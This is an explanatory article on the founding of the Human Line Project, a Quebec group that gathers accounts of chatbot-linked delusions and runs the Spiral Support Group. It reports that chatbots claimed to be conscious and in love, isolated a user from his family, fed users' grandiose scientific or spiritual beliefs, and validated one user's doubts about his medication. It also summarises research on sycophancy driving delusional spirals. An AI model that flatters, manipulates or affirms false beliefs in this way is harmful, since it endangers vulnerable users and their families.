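# The Founding of the Human Line Project

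## What happened to Etienne Brisson's relative, and what was known about such cases?

The Human Line Project is an organisation in Trois-Rivières, Quebec, that collects accounts of psychological harm linked to AI chatbots, runs a peer support group, and connects people with researchers, lawyers and journalists. Etienne Brisson, then 25, started it in 2025 after a relative came to believe that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was conscious, and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson had dropped out of university and made his living flipping houses, coaching businesses and managing crews of student painters, according to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), a profile for the Canadian news site The Logic.

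### The episode of March 2025

Most public information about the episode comes from that profile and from Brisson's testimony to a Canadian House of Commons committee in January 2026. The relative, a man in his fifties, began using ChatGPT in March 2025 to help him write a book. His use was ordinary at first, but the conversations grew more personal, and the chatbot began to produce statements that it was becoming conscious and alive. Brisson testified that the man believed this "100%" and went from working on the book to complete conviction in six days.

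The family learned of it from an email in which the man said he had developed a sentient AI, based on ChatGPT, that was capable of love. It was called AlisS, a name Brisson thinks ChatGPT chose. The man also claimed that AlisS had passed the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether a questioner can tell its conversation from a person's. He hoped to build a lucrative business on AlisS and asked Brisson to help market it because Brisson was an entrepreneur.

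Brisson read the conversations and, at his relative's request, questioned AlisS himself. He told the committee that he was trying to "break the game" by asking about humanity, love and consciousness. Every answer drew the relative further in. The test probably could not have shown whether AlisS was conscious. A language model generates text that fits the conversation so far, and by then the conversation was about a conscious being called AlisS, so the model was likely to produce a moving answer about love either way.

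After about six days, the man began to shut his family out. Patriquin reports that within a week of the email he had cut off everyone except Brisson. According to Brisson, ChatGPT had told the man that his family did not believe in him and that only it did. Brisson's worried mother called the police, who found that he seemed not to have eaten or slept in days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. By Brisson's count, this was six days after the man broke with his family.

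He kept writing to AlisS from the ward. "They've locked me in for 21 days," he told it. The reply began "I'm here, my love" and continued, "I haven't left you. And I will never leave you." Another reply assured him that he had spoken the truth and that "they didn't hear you. It's not fair." Being taken to hospital by the police might have given him a reason to doubt, but the first reply expressed the devotion he believed AlisS capable of, and the second described other people's disbelief as unfair to a man who had told the truth. The chatbot also promised to use the 21 days to help him write a book chapter about AI sentience.

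The man went home in mid-April. If he stayed the full 21 days, the police call came in the last week of March. By November, Brisson was telling Patriquin that his relative now understood that AlisS had caused his psychosis, but had found it hard to leave the "profound connection" and still occasionally used ChatGPT. Brisson later told The Hustle, in *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, that the man was in recovery and ashamed, with "some wish that it was real".

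Patriquin viewed screenshots of the man's exchanges with AlisS, which are the source for the replies from the hospital stay. Brisson is the only source for the six-day timetable, his attempts to test the chatbot, and the chatbot's remarks about the family. He told the committee that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who testified beside him, had read some of the transcripts, and he offered to share them with anyone who asked. The quoted messages date from after the belief had taken hold, so they document how the chatbot sustained it but reveal little about how it began. The profile and the testimony both state that the man had no history of mental illness, but neither gives a diagnosis or quotes a doctor. They also differ on how long the interactions lasted before he was hospitalized. The Logic's summary describes weeks of interactions, while Brisson's figures add up to less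 than two weeks.

### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychosis is a broader term. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist interviewed for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, defines it as having at least one of delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour and disorganised speech. "AI psychosis" is an informal label for delusions that arise or deepen during heavy chatbot use.

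Girgis says most people hold a few odd ideas with partial conviction, and he calls an idea a delusion only when conviction reaches 100 per cent. In his account, the chatbot typically reinforces an idea the person already has rather than introducing it, and conviction rises from 20 per cent to 30, or from 99 to 100.

Researchers most often blame this on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a bias towards messages that please users by agreeing with them and validating their opinions. It emerges from a common training method in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

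Chandra and colleagues built a small mathematical model to see whether sycophancy alone could produce a delusion. A user is unsure about some yes-or-no question, say whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. In each round four things happen:

1. The user voices one side of the question, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a three-in-five chance of pointing to the truth.
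3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial reply picks at random. A sycophantic reply picks whatever best supports the side the user has just voiced, and makes it up if need be.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

With these numbers, each reply supporting the false answer multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5. Belief in it rises from 50 per cent to 60 after one such reply and to about 69 after two. It passes 99 per cent, the researchers' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral, once the false answer has received twelve more supporting replies than the true one. The process also reinforces itself, because a user who leans towards the false answer voices it more often and so receives more support for it.

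The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never passed the mark with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. One sycophantic reply in ten was enough to raise the rate significantly, and the paper cites measurements showing that real models are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy did not remove the problem either.

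This simulation casts doubt on the assumption that only someone already ill or unusually gullible could end up in the same situation as Brisson's relative. But it models a perfect reasoner considering a single question, so it cannot establish what happened to any actual person.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. They found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. AlisS looks typical of the chatbots in this material. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it back within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued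 for more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Such claims may keep people in the conversation, or deeply engaged users may prompt them. The participants were volunteers, some of whose logs came through the Human Line Project itself, and there was no comparison group of unharmed users, so the findings describe bad cases but not how common they are.

### Was it the April 2025 update?

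On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described the result as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Brisson's relative had already left hospital by then, so the update cannot explain his episode. In April, OpenAI also extended ChatGPT's memory to a user's past conversations, but this was after the man's admission, so it cannot explain the episode either.

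GPT-4o's sycophancy predated the incident that made it famous. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that a default personality designed to be supportive could have unintended side effects. Adler told the House of Commons of Canada committee that OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before release, although he had run such tests himself for less than a dollar. In a later audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one reviewer recorded that GPT-4o "claimed consciousness" in a test chat and urged the user to "stay with me", whereas the notes on its successor, GPT-5, describe a model that mostly avoided such claims. Neither account of the relative's case names the model he used, though GPT-4o is the most likely candidate.

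### The standing of the label

"AI psychosis" has never been a diagnosis. In August 2025, Stanford psychiatry professor Ashleigh Golden told The Washington Post (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) that the term was "not in any clinical diagnostic manual" but described a real and concerning pattern. Ten months later, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) still called it a working construct, not a validated clinical entity, in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*.

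Some clinicians doubt that AI psychosis is as common as the coverage suggests. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when the news stories began, but it never came. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he proposes replacing the label with four roles that a chatbot can play. It can be the catalyst of symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, the amplifier of an existing illness, the co-author of a story that pushes the user towards risky acts, or the object of the delusion. Torous considers true catalyst cases very rare and very hard to prove, especially from media reports, which may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts.

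On Brisson's account, AlisS was certainly the object of the belief. The public facts do not establish whether it was also the catalyst, which is the question that matters for the Human Line Project. Days without sleep can push a predisposed person into psychosis, and Torous notes that heavy users often stay up all night. But sleeplessness can also be an early sign of an episode that is under way for other reasons. The lost sleep that the police observed could therefore mean that the chatbot set off the illness, or that the illness had already begun and came to focus on the chatbot.

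Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the term is misleading because it covers people whose existing illness got worse, people who fell ill for the first time, and people who fell in love with a chatbot. One published definition is so broad that it would include worsening worry and insomnia. Delusions with the same theme can also have different causes: a patient may be convinced that the neighbours are spying on him because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different treatment. The same could be true of delusions about AI. Nielsen and Osler do think that something is new, which they call "existential drift". A chatbot gives the user the feeling of sharing a world with someone else while that world becomes steadily more private. This fairly describes Brisson's relative, who had broken with nearly all his family but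 still had AlisS to agree with him.

Other researchers use different names for the same subject. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which describes a symptom without specifying a diagnosis, and *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions". Separating the chatbot's role from prior vulnerability is difficult even with medical records. An early clinical report, *You’re Not Crazy*, describes a woman who was admitted to hospital believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was already taking an antidepressant and a stimulant. Her delusions resolved under treatment, and she was discharged with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note to rule out bipolar disorder.

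### What a family could find in March 2025

There had been warnings. Nielsen and Osler cite works on whether chatbots can induce or amplify delusions, including a 2023 paper by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard. They also recount two earlier cases that had reached the courts. Jaswant Singh Chail tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, after a companion chatbot on Replika had called his plan "very wise". Sewell Setzer III, aged fourteen, killed himself in February 2024 after intensive exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. Both had been using products built for companionship or role-play, so their cases were poor precedents for that of a man in his fifties writing a book with a general-purpose assistant.

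In March 2025, the month of the episode, the American Psychological Association (APA) warned that chatbots might keep a person in crisis from seeking a trained therapist or, in extreme cases, "encourage them to harm themselves or others", as quoted in UC Irvine's *The era of ‘AI psychosis’ is here. Are you a possible victim?* (2025). The warning was about chatbots used in place of therapy, so it offered little to relatives of someone who had not been looking for therapy. In August, an APA official still spoke of "just a lot of anecdotal stories" in a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, and the association's expert panel had yet to produce guidance.

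Brisson told the House of Commons of Canada committee that he looked online for anyone discussing what had happened and found a few studies by experts who had predicted it, "but there was nothing in place". The family had relied on the police and a psychiatric ward. Brisson began looking for other people who had been through the same thing before his relative came home.

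## How did Brisson start the Human Line Project?

According to The Hustle, Brisson contacted policymakers, lawyers and academics across Canada and the United States before he looked for other cases. He said they knew that chatbots were causing or worsening mental health problems, but "they didn't have proper research". He expected regulation of a new technology to take decades.

One of the lawyers was Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit in Washington, D.C. She was already co-counsel in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, which made her one of very few lawyers with a chatbot case in court. According to Patriquin, Brisson approached her in March 2025. Jain recalled trying to work out "who was legitimate, who was not", and said she set up a meeting with Brisson because he seemed sincere and was willing to share his materials. He probably had little to share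 at that point beyond his relative's conversations. It took the two a while to find a way to work together.

Brisson decided that he needed a proof of concept, which meant showing that his relative was not the only one.

Brisson has given two versions of what he expected to find. He told The Hustle that his "first reaction" was that this would be "the next mass tort", a wave of lawsuits by many people harmed by the same kind of product. But he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in January 2026 that "we thought that this was an isolated case", involving a vulnerable man, and unlikely to happen often (*Evidence*, 2026). The second version fits better with his surprise at the first replies. He told Patriquin that he remembered thinking, "Wow, this is huge, and I'm not alone in this."

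### The search of Reddit

Those replies came from Reddit, where people had begun describing their own or their relatives' experiences with chatbots. Brisson looked for such posts, sent the writers private messages and invited them to fill in a form. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he said he contacted "probably 25 people" in the first week and received around ten responses. Six respondents reported a death or a hospital stay.

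Patriquin also reports ten replies and six severe cases, but writes that Brisson sent his questionnaires to more than 100 people. Both figures could be right if Brisson sent 25 messages in the first week and more than 100 over the whole early search. Ten replies to 25 messages is a 40 per cent response rate, which is high for a stranger asking about a psychiatric crisis, while ten replies to more than 100 would be unremarkable. Brisson's description of the week supports the higher rate.

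The startling proportion of severe cases, six out of ten, can't be generalised to ordinary chatbot users, because Brisson had written only to people who had already posted about delusions. Those with the worst stories may also have had the most reason to answer. Patriquin words the result carefully, as replies that "involved claims of" hospitalisations or deaths, and neither account mentions a check against medical records. These limits mattered less for Brisson's immediate purpose. He wanted to know whether anyone else had been through what his family had, and even two or three truthful replies would have answered that.

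### What the questionnaire asks

Brisson wrote two questionnaires. Patriquin says they asked people about either their own experiences or those of friends and relatives, so there was presumably one for each. Michigan Public mentions a single Google form, a free online survey, which may have contained both questionnaires.

The project could hardly have worked without accounts from relatives. People who have died can't report their own cases, and someone who still believes that a chatbot has come to life is unlikely to fill in a form about the harm it has done. Brisson's own relative would not have done so in March 2025. But while a wife or brother can see that someone has lost a job or been taken away in an ambulance, they may have to guess what the person believed or what the chatbot wrote.

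Patriquin gives examples of the questions:

- Has the person lost a job or been in hospital?
- Does the person believe that the AI is conscious, alive or a real person?
- How has the person's behaviour changed since the conversations with the chatbot began?

The question about jobs and hospitals covers events that someone could in principle verify. The one about consciousness seems to come directly from the AlisS episode and may suit some cases better than others, since a person can become deluded about a mathematical discovery without caring whether the chatbot is alive. The question about behaviour is useful for comparing before and after, but it is worded as though the start of the chatbot conversations was the turning point. Patriquin's examples include nothing on earlier mental illness, drugs or sleep, all of which a psychiatrist would need to know about to separate the chatbot's part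 from other causes.

*AI Psychosis*, a spring 2026 article by AMI-Quebec, a charity that supports the families of people with mental illness, describes the accounts that the project collects as anonymous. This probably means that the project publishes them without names. The project must learn who some respondents are, because it also refers people to counsellors, lawyers, journalists and researchers, and needs a way to reach them. Brisson found the earliest respondents himself, through their Reddit accounts.

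In November 2025, after the form was created, staff and volunteers were still searching Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and sending questionnaires to the people who had posted them, or to worried friends and relatives. Other people came to the project on their own. The press had begun to mention it, and by spring 2026 it had a website with a resources page, to which AMI-Quebec directed readers concerned about themselves or someone close to them.

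These two routes bring in different people. Searching the forums finds people willing to write about a crisis in public, sometimes while it is still going on. The website and the news coverage mostly attract people who already suspect that a chatbot is to blame. Neither route will reach someone who is deluded, says nothing online and has no family paying attention. An episode could also be counted twice if a man answers a message on Reddit and his sister later finds the website, and anonymity would make the duplicate harder to spot.

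### When did the project begin?

Patriquin writes that Brisson launched the project at the end of March 2025, while his relative was still in hospital. The Hustle also dates the launch to March, during the hospital stay. But Harrison Dupré writes in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, a November 2025 article for the technology site Futurism, that Brisson founded it "over the summer". Brisson told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 26 January 2026 that eight months had passed "since we started building the Human Line from scratch", which would put the start in late May.

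The March date is only just consistent with the hospital dates. A 21-day stay that ended in mid-April must have begun in late March, on the 21st at the earliest, so the relative was in hospital at the end of that month. If Brisson did nothing until the police had taken his relative away, he had at most ten days to approach the professionals, give up on them, write two questionnaires, search Reddit and launch a project. He may have started earlier, while the man was still at home and writing to AlisS. However, Patriquin places much of the outreach in "the weeks following" the breakdown.

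*AI-Induced Delusions Are Driving Some Users to Psych Wards, Suicide* (Burg and Dorman, 2025) dates the chatbot's claim to be conscious to late March. Brisson says his relative broke with the family after that claim and was hospitalized six days later, so the admission would fall in the last few days of March at the earliest, and possibly in April. The article also reports that Brisson believes his relative was probably using the sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI released that version too late to fit these dates, so Brisson must be wrong about either the version or the month, and several accounts agree on March.

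Michigan Public gives a different account of the beginning, in which the Human Line "started off as a handful of people" chatting on Reddit. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, was among them, and it calls Brisson "another founding member". This cannot have happened in March, because Brooks's delusion began only in May. Michigan Public uses the name "Human Line" for the support group, which Harrison Dupré treats as a separate community that the project manages. Futurism first reported on that community in July, when it had about two dozen active members, so it must have formed between May and July.

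Most of the conflict between the sources disappears if they are dating different stages of the project. In late March or the first days of April, Brisson began collecting people's stories with a form and a Reddit account. Patriquin also counts the project's cases from the start of April. From late May Brisson was building an organisation, and by July there was a group that an outsider could join. "March" would then be a fair date for Brisson's own effort and "summer" for the organisation the public came to know. This is a reconstruction, and nearly all the early dates come from Brisson's memory. He could probably settle the matter, because Google's forms record the time of each response.

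### The name and the plan

Brisson told Patriquin that the name refers to the necessary divide between human and machine. His relative had lost sight of that divide within days. Brisson also connects the name with a broader unease about technology: "I don't want to live in a world of cyborgs in 40 years."

Descriptions of the project's purpose have shifted slightly. In September 2025 Burg and Dorman wrote that it campaigned for "emotional safety and ethical accountability" from AI developers and gathered accounts from people who blamed chatbots for harm. Brisson told MPs the plan was "to work with people who have experienced this first-hand". In 2026 he told The Hustle that he and his colleagues were trying "to accelerate the timeline for better solutions" by raising public awareness and holding companies to account.

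AMI-Quebec adds that the project does not aim to stop the progress of AI. In his testimony, Brisson did not ask for a halt to AI development, but he argued that developers should have to study their products before release, as drug makers do, and that since the effects were now known, it would be possible to "take the model off the market". Another witness at the hearing, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban on superintelligence.

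Brisson expects change to begin in the courts and end with government rules, and the collected accounts are meant to start this process. A person who fills in the questionnaire may have a legal claim, and the project can introduce them to a lawyer such as Jain. Lawsuits then cost the companies money or lead to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Researchers can also use the accounts as evidence for lawmakers. When an MP asked how Canada could control companies based abroad, Brisson answered that Canadians could still sue in the United States, as Brooks had already done.

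Brisson's model is the tobacco industry, which he said responded only "when it started hurting their pockets", not when the reports came out. Miotti drew a different lesson from tobacco, that governments had to regulate because the companies knew cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, also doubted that the courts would be enough. He told the committee that ordinary liability law could not deal with harms on the scale that scientists and company heads were describing, and that AI companies in the United States were already denying liability for some existing harms. But Adler and Miotti worried mostly about future systems that nobody can control, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Brisson was concerned with people who had already been harmed, and for them the courts are a more natural place to start.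 The weak point of his plan is that a lawsuit may not lead to a general rule, because a company can settle with the people who sue it without changing anything for everyone else.

Brisson was less clear about where research fits in. In one answer to the committee, he named litigation as the first part of the response, then said that "we need to understand first" what happens in the brain and in society, with litigation to follow. In practice the lawsuits came first. Jain's organisation had filed seven against OpenAI in autumn 2025, and in January 2026 Brisson was still telling MPs that existing research rested on hypotheses. He said the project had real data but the studies needed funding.

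### Staff, legal status and money

Brisson ran the project with Benjamin Dorey, a 22-year-old he had once mentored in business, who became its vice-president. By late November 2025 they had about 15 employees and volunteers. Patriquin does not say how many were paid, but most were presumably volunteers, since the project had no paid staff for at least its first five months. It hired its first employee, Brooks, that September according to Patriquin, or October according to The Hustle.

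The Human Line Project's legal status is uncertain. The Hustle calls it a nonprofit and Harrison Dupré calls it a "grassroots advocacy organization", while one MP on the committee addressed Brisson as the head of a company and Brisson did not correct the MP. None of them cites a registration. "Nonprofit" may mean a corporation with that legal form or just a group that does not try to make money. In Canada, a registered charity can give its donors tax receipts and an ordinary non-profit generally cannot, so a project meant to run on donations would benefit from being a charity.

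Brisson and Dorey have funded the project themselves so far, putting in $65,000 of their savings (presumably in Canadian dollars) by November 2025. They expected to spend another $350,000 on expansion over the following year. That is about $29,000 a month, more than three times the roughly $8,000 a month they had put in over the eight months from the end of March. Patriquin names no outside donor who might provide the money. Brisson wanted the project "as big as possible" so that it could keep pace with AI, and he was not worried about funding because he thought that "if you do something good, the money will follow".

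According to The Hustle's profile, which appeared after April 2026, the project was still self-funded. Brisson thought he might be able to sustain it for another year and a half with the proceeds of his earlier businesses, until the autumn of 2027 or a little later. After that he would need another source of revenue. His ambitions had grown to include university partnerships, educational tools and perhaps a "safe" social media platform, and he imagined the project becoming something between a group of grassroots activists and a hospital.

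## How did the support group form, and how does it work?

The project's support group began, probably in June 2025, as a chat among four people who had found each other through Reddit. Members call a delusional episode with a chatbot a "spiral" and a person who has had one a "spiraler", so the group became the Spiral Support Group. Three of the four founders are publicly known. They are Allan Brooks, whose spiral had just ended; a man known as "Dex", whose wife was still in hers; and, apparently, Brisson.

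The name "Human Line" is used in two ways, which also makes it unclear who founded what. Bond (2026), in *AI chatbots upended their lives. They found support from each other*, a radio report for the American public broadcaster NPR, used it only for the group, as did the longer written version that Michigan Public carried. In that usage, Brisson is one of several founders. Patriquin and The Hustle call him the founder of the whole effort, and the news agency AFP credits him with setting up the online community as well.

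*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a Toronto Life profile of Brooks, distinguishes most clearly between the project and the support group. According to the profile, Brisson and Benjamin Dorey had already founded the project when Brisson contacted Brooks, and Brisson and Brooks later launched the group's server. Brisson belonged to both from early on, so there may never have been a formal decision to put the group under the project. By November 2025, the project was managing the group and paying Brooks to oversee its moderators.

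### Allan Brooks

Brooks was a corporate recruiter and single father of three in Cobourg, Ontario. On 6 May 2025 he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. Milton reports that within 36 messages ChatGPT was telling him he had "pierced the veil". When Brooks objected that he had never finished high school, it answered that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. It named his idea "chronoarithmics", a supposed mathematics in which numbers change over time, and claimed that the two of them had used it to break modern encryption. Brooks wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. He was soon spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and checking the street for a black van.

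Brooks kept having doubts and repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy. He also described the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that if it were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he asked Gemini about the same theory again, this time as a neutral, hypothetical question, and it put the odds of such a discovery close to zero. For half an hour Brooks pasted each chatbot's answers into the other, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real.

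Brooks says that he had no history of mental illness and that the shame he felt afterwards led to suicidal thoughts. He posted warnings in online AI communities. Brisson noticed one on Reddit and sent him the questionnaire. They bonded over both being Canadian, and Brooks told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had talked to who "knew exactly what I was talking about".

The project hired Brooks that autumn, but he did not resign from his recruiting job to work for the Human Line full time until the end of 2025, according to Milton. He presumably did both jobs until then, and a gradual start might explain why some sources date his hiring to September and others to October.

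### From two dozen members to 400

That July, Futurism published the first report on the group, Harrison Dupré's *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"*. The blog Boing Boing (2025) quoted the article's description of "one early connection", a Toronto man in his late forties who had asked ChatGPT about pi and spiralled for three weeks. The man was evidently Brooks, who told his story to The New York Times under his own name later that summer.

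Michigan Public reports that members at first spent much of their time reading transcripts of chatbot conversations and teaching themselves how language models work. The Reddit chat became unwieldy as more people joined, so the group moved to Discord, where a community can run its own text channels and audio and video calls. Mutual support gradually became the main activity.

| Date | Members | Source |
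|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About two dozen (active members) | Harrison Dupré |
| Summer 2025, before the move to Discord | 60 | Milton |
| November 2025 | Nearly 200 | Harrison Dupré |
| January 2026 | Around 200 | Bond |
| About May 2026 | 300 | AFP |
| 2026, after April | About 400 | The Hustle |

NPR updated its written article in August 2026 but kept the figure of around 200, which is almost certainly the January count. The project also keeps a separate tally of cases, which can be confused with its membership. In *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, an article for the Emirati newspaper The National, Longmore (2025) writes that the project had gathered data from "about 200 members", but people can fill in the questionnaire without joining the group, and some members may not have filled it in.

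Membership is also a poor measure of how many people take part. According to The Hustle, about 20 people attend meetings each week, or one member in twenty. Others may use only the text channels, and some have probably stopped participating.

### Getting in

At first the server was easy to enter. Several people still deep in crisis got in and posted long, often AI-written messages about their delusions, or argued with members that their chatbots were alive. Harrison Dupré describes these incidents as tense and stressful, while The Hustle describes trolling by "AI acolytes or defenders". The two descriptions may well cover some of the same people, since someone convinced that a chatbot is conscious will look like a troll to a group that exists to deny it.

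Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before granting access. The newcomer then writes an introduction explaining what brought them there, and can read everyone else's. Moderators have found that this quickly shows people how much their story resembles the others. This helps because many of the delusions involve being uniquely chosen. Someone who believes that they alone can save the world can read introductions by other people whose chatbots told them the same thing, so nobody has to argue with them.

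Chad Nicholls, a 49-year-old software engineer and entrepreneur, believed that he and ChatGPT were training all language models to feel empathy. ChatGPT told him that he was the only person qualified for the work. He wore a Bluetooth headset so that he could keep listening to it, and at the worst point he talked to it from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. When he saw Brooks on CNN describing very similar claims from a chatbot, he thought, "what are the odds?" His spiral had lasted six months by the time he wrote to Brooks, who added him to the Discord.

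James, a man from upstate New York who uses only his middle name in public, had a similar experience. He had spent $900 on computer equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI and still believed in the mission when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. He is now a moderator.

### Spiralers and relatives

Dex is one of the friends and family members who make up the other half of the group. His wife had begun to behave erratically and to speak and write in what seemed like a foreign language. After discovering that she was communicating with what she believed were spirits inside ChatGPT, he went to Reddit for an explanation. He uses a pseudonym because they are divorcing and have two young children. At first he hoped that talking to spiralers would show him how to reach her. He told Bond that he has given up on that, and that helping others is "like wish fulfillment for what I wish I had had".

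Many spiralers, especially early in recovery, need to go through the delusion in detail, including what the chatbot promised them and what its words meant. A relative may find this unbearable. Dex told Michigan Public that the hardest case is someone just out of a spiral who still speaks of their own bot with reverence. The group therefore gave friends and family their own channel, and it holds separate weekly video calls for them and for spiralers.

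Most channels and a general weekly call remain open to everyone, though. James finds it useful to hear from the families because it shows him where his own spiral could have ended. Dex says relatives learn how important and "intimately heard" the chatbot made people feel. This can be painful, he says, because it made him wonder whether he had failed to make his wife feel the same way.

The Hustle reports that the group holds four meetings a week and that members are online around the clock, so someone tempted to open ChatGPT at three in the morning can write to a person instead. The group is like the chatbot in this respect, but James values the differences. People disagree with him and take their time to reply, and after months with ChatGPT he found any conversation with "friction" hard. Members also share photos of pets and meals and remind each other to go outside, and a few meet every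 week to make art.

Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some newcomers join "half in it", go back to the chatbot, and return three days, a week or ten days later. When someone disappears, the moderators write to tell them they can come back. Some who return just read for a while, or sit in on a call with their camera and microphone off.

### LEAP

The harder problem for families is what to say to someone who is still convinced and has no interest in a support group. The technology site 404 Media, in *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, observed that no handbook or programme existed for this. Brisson recommends a method called LEAP, which came from work with other forms of psychosis. Its source is *I'm Not Sick, I Don't Need Help!*, a book by the psychologist Xavier Amador for people whose relatives do not recognise that they are ill. *The LEAP Method for Communicating with Resistant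 Loved Ones* (2025), a short guide for caregivers, describes it as a way to build trust without confrontation. The four letters stand for four steps:

- **Listen:** let the person explain the belief, and repeat it back to them without correcting it.
- **Empathise:** respond to the feelings that come with the belief, such as fear or pride, without endorsing the belief.
- **Agree:** look for facts and wishes that both sides honestly share, and leave the rest as an open disagreement.
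- **Partner:** work together on one of the shared wishes.

The Hustle gives the first step as "learn", which is a mistake.

Using LEAP with Brisson's relative, the family could have asked what AlisS meant to him, acknowledged how exciting it must be, agreed that he had not slept for days, and tried to do something about the sleep, all without telling him that AlisS was only a program. A relative who uses LEAP agrees only with what they think is true. This makes the third step different from the sycophancy of the chatbot, which agreed with nearly everything, though the two may sound uncomfortably similar.

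### Which delusions give way?

The moderators find scientific delusions easier to break than spiritual, religious or conspiratorial ones. Someone can check a proof or run code, but religion is already a matter of personal belief. Brooks asks, "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" He says some people no longer need ChatGPT, because they "see their delusion in everything". In The Hustle he adds a third kind of delusion, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict and reinforces a sense of persecution.

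Several members' stories fit this. Joe Alary, a Toronto man in his fifties, spent more than $25,000 on equipment for an AI companion called AImee, which had persuaded him that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. The episode ended when programmers he had hired to build an interface for AImee found that he had been saving over the same file every day and had only a few blocks of meaningless code.

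But Tom Millar, a former prison officer from Sudbury, Ontario, sent dozens of physics papers to journals, and their lack of interest did not change his mind. He began to doubt only when he read about another Canadian with a similar story, about a month after his wife had left him. Adam Thomas, whose delusion was closer to the spiritual kind, did encounter something like a disproof. With ChatGPT's encouragement, he had followed an "internal compass" into the desert of eastern Oregon, where he ran out of money and locked his keys in his van. He asked himself why, if the mission was real, he had been "dragged into nothing". The subject of a delusion may therefore matter less than whether it leads the person to expect something that visibly fails to happen.

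Brisson and Brooks both say they have the most success with people who have already started to doubt. This is plausible, but the group would probably see the same pattern even if it had little effect, because people who doubt are more likely to apply and may have been about to recover anyway. Brooks and Thomas had both broken with their chatbots before they had a group to join, and news coverage first led Nicholls and James to doubt theirs. Moderators and members say the group has pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown, but the publicly described cases mostly show it helping people stay out of a spiral they had already begun to leave. Brooks gets about as many emails from people still in a spiral, who insist that he was onto something, as from people who, like Nicholls, have begun to doubt.

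### Should untrained peers be doing this?

Psychosis is a medical emergency, and most of the group's moderators are not clinicians. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* says it is critical to get professional help for someone who may be losing touch with reality, and that people do better in the long run the sooner they receive specialised care. A support group could do harm if a family relied on it instead of professional care and delayed treatment by weeks.

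The group replies that it does not offer or replace therapy. Brisson says he is neither a therapist nor a psychiatrist, and the project refers people to mental health professionals. Some members do have training. A handful of mental health professionals have joined, and Micky Small, who describes herself in *Supporting Someone in an AI Spiral* as a moderator of the Discord, used to be a counsellor for the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, according to Longmore. Small went through her own spiral with ChatGPT and now offers families a free email course that includes a lesson on when a situation is more than they can handle alone.

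This answers only part of the objection. Brooks says one of the group's two purposes is to "help break people out" of spirals, which means trying to change the course of a delusion, whatever the group calls it. People can also be in danger when they stop believing the delusion. Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker whom AFP interviewed for its article on the group, attempted suicide after he realised that everything he had believed about his chatbot was a lie.

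Professional care did not always address patients' chatbot use, which a former spiraler would probably have asked about first. Biesma's first psychiatric hospital let him keep using ChatGPT, as did the one that treated Brisson's relative. Alary left a psychiatric ward with a prescription for mood stabilisers and refused to take them after AImee validated his doubts about the drugs.

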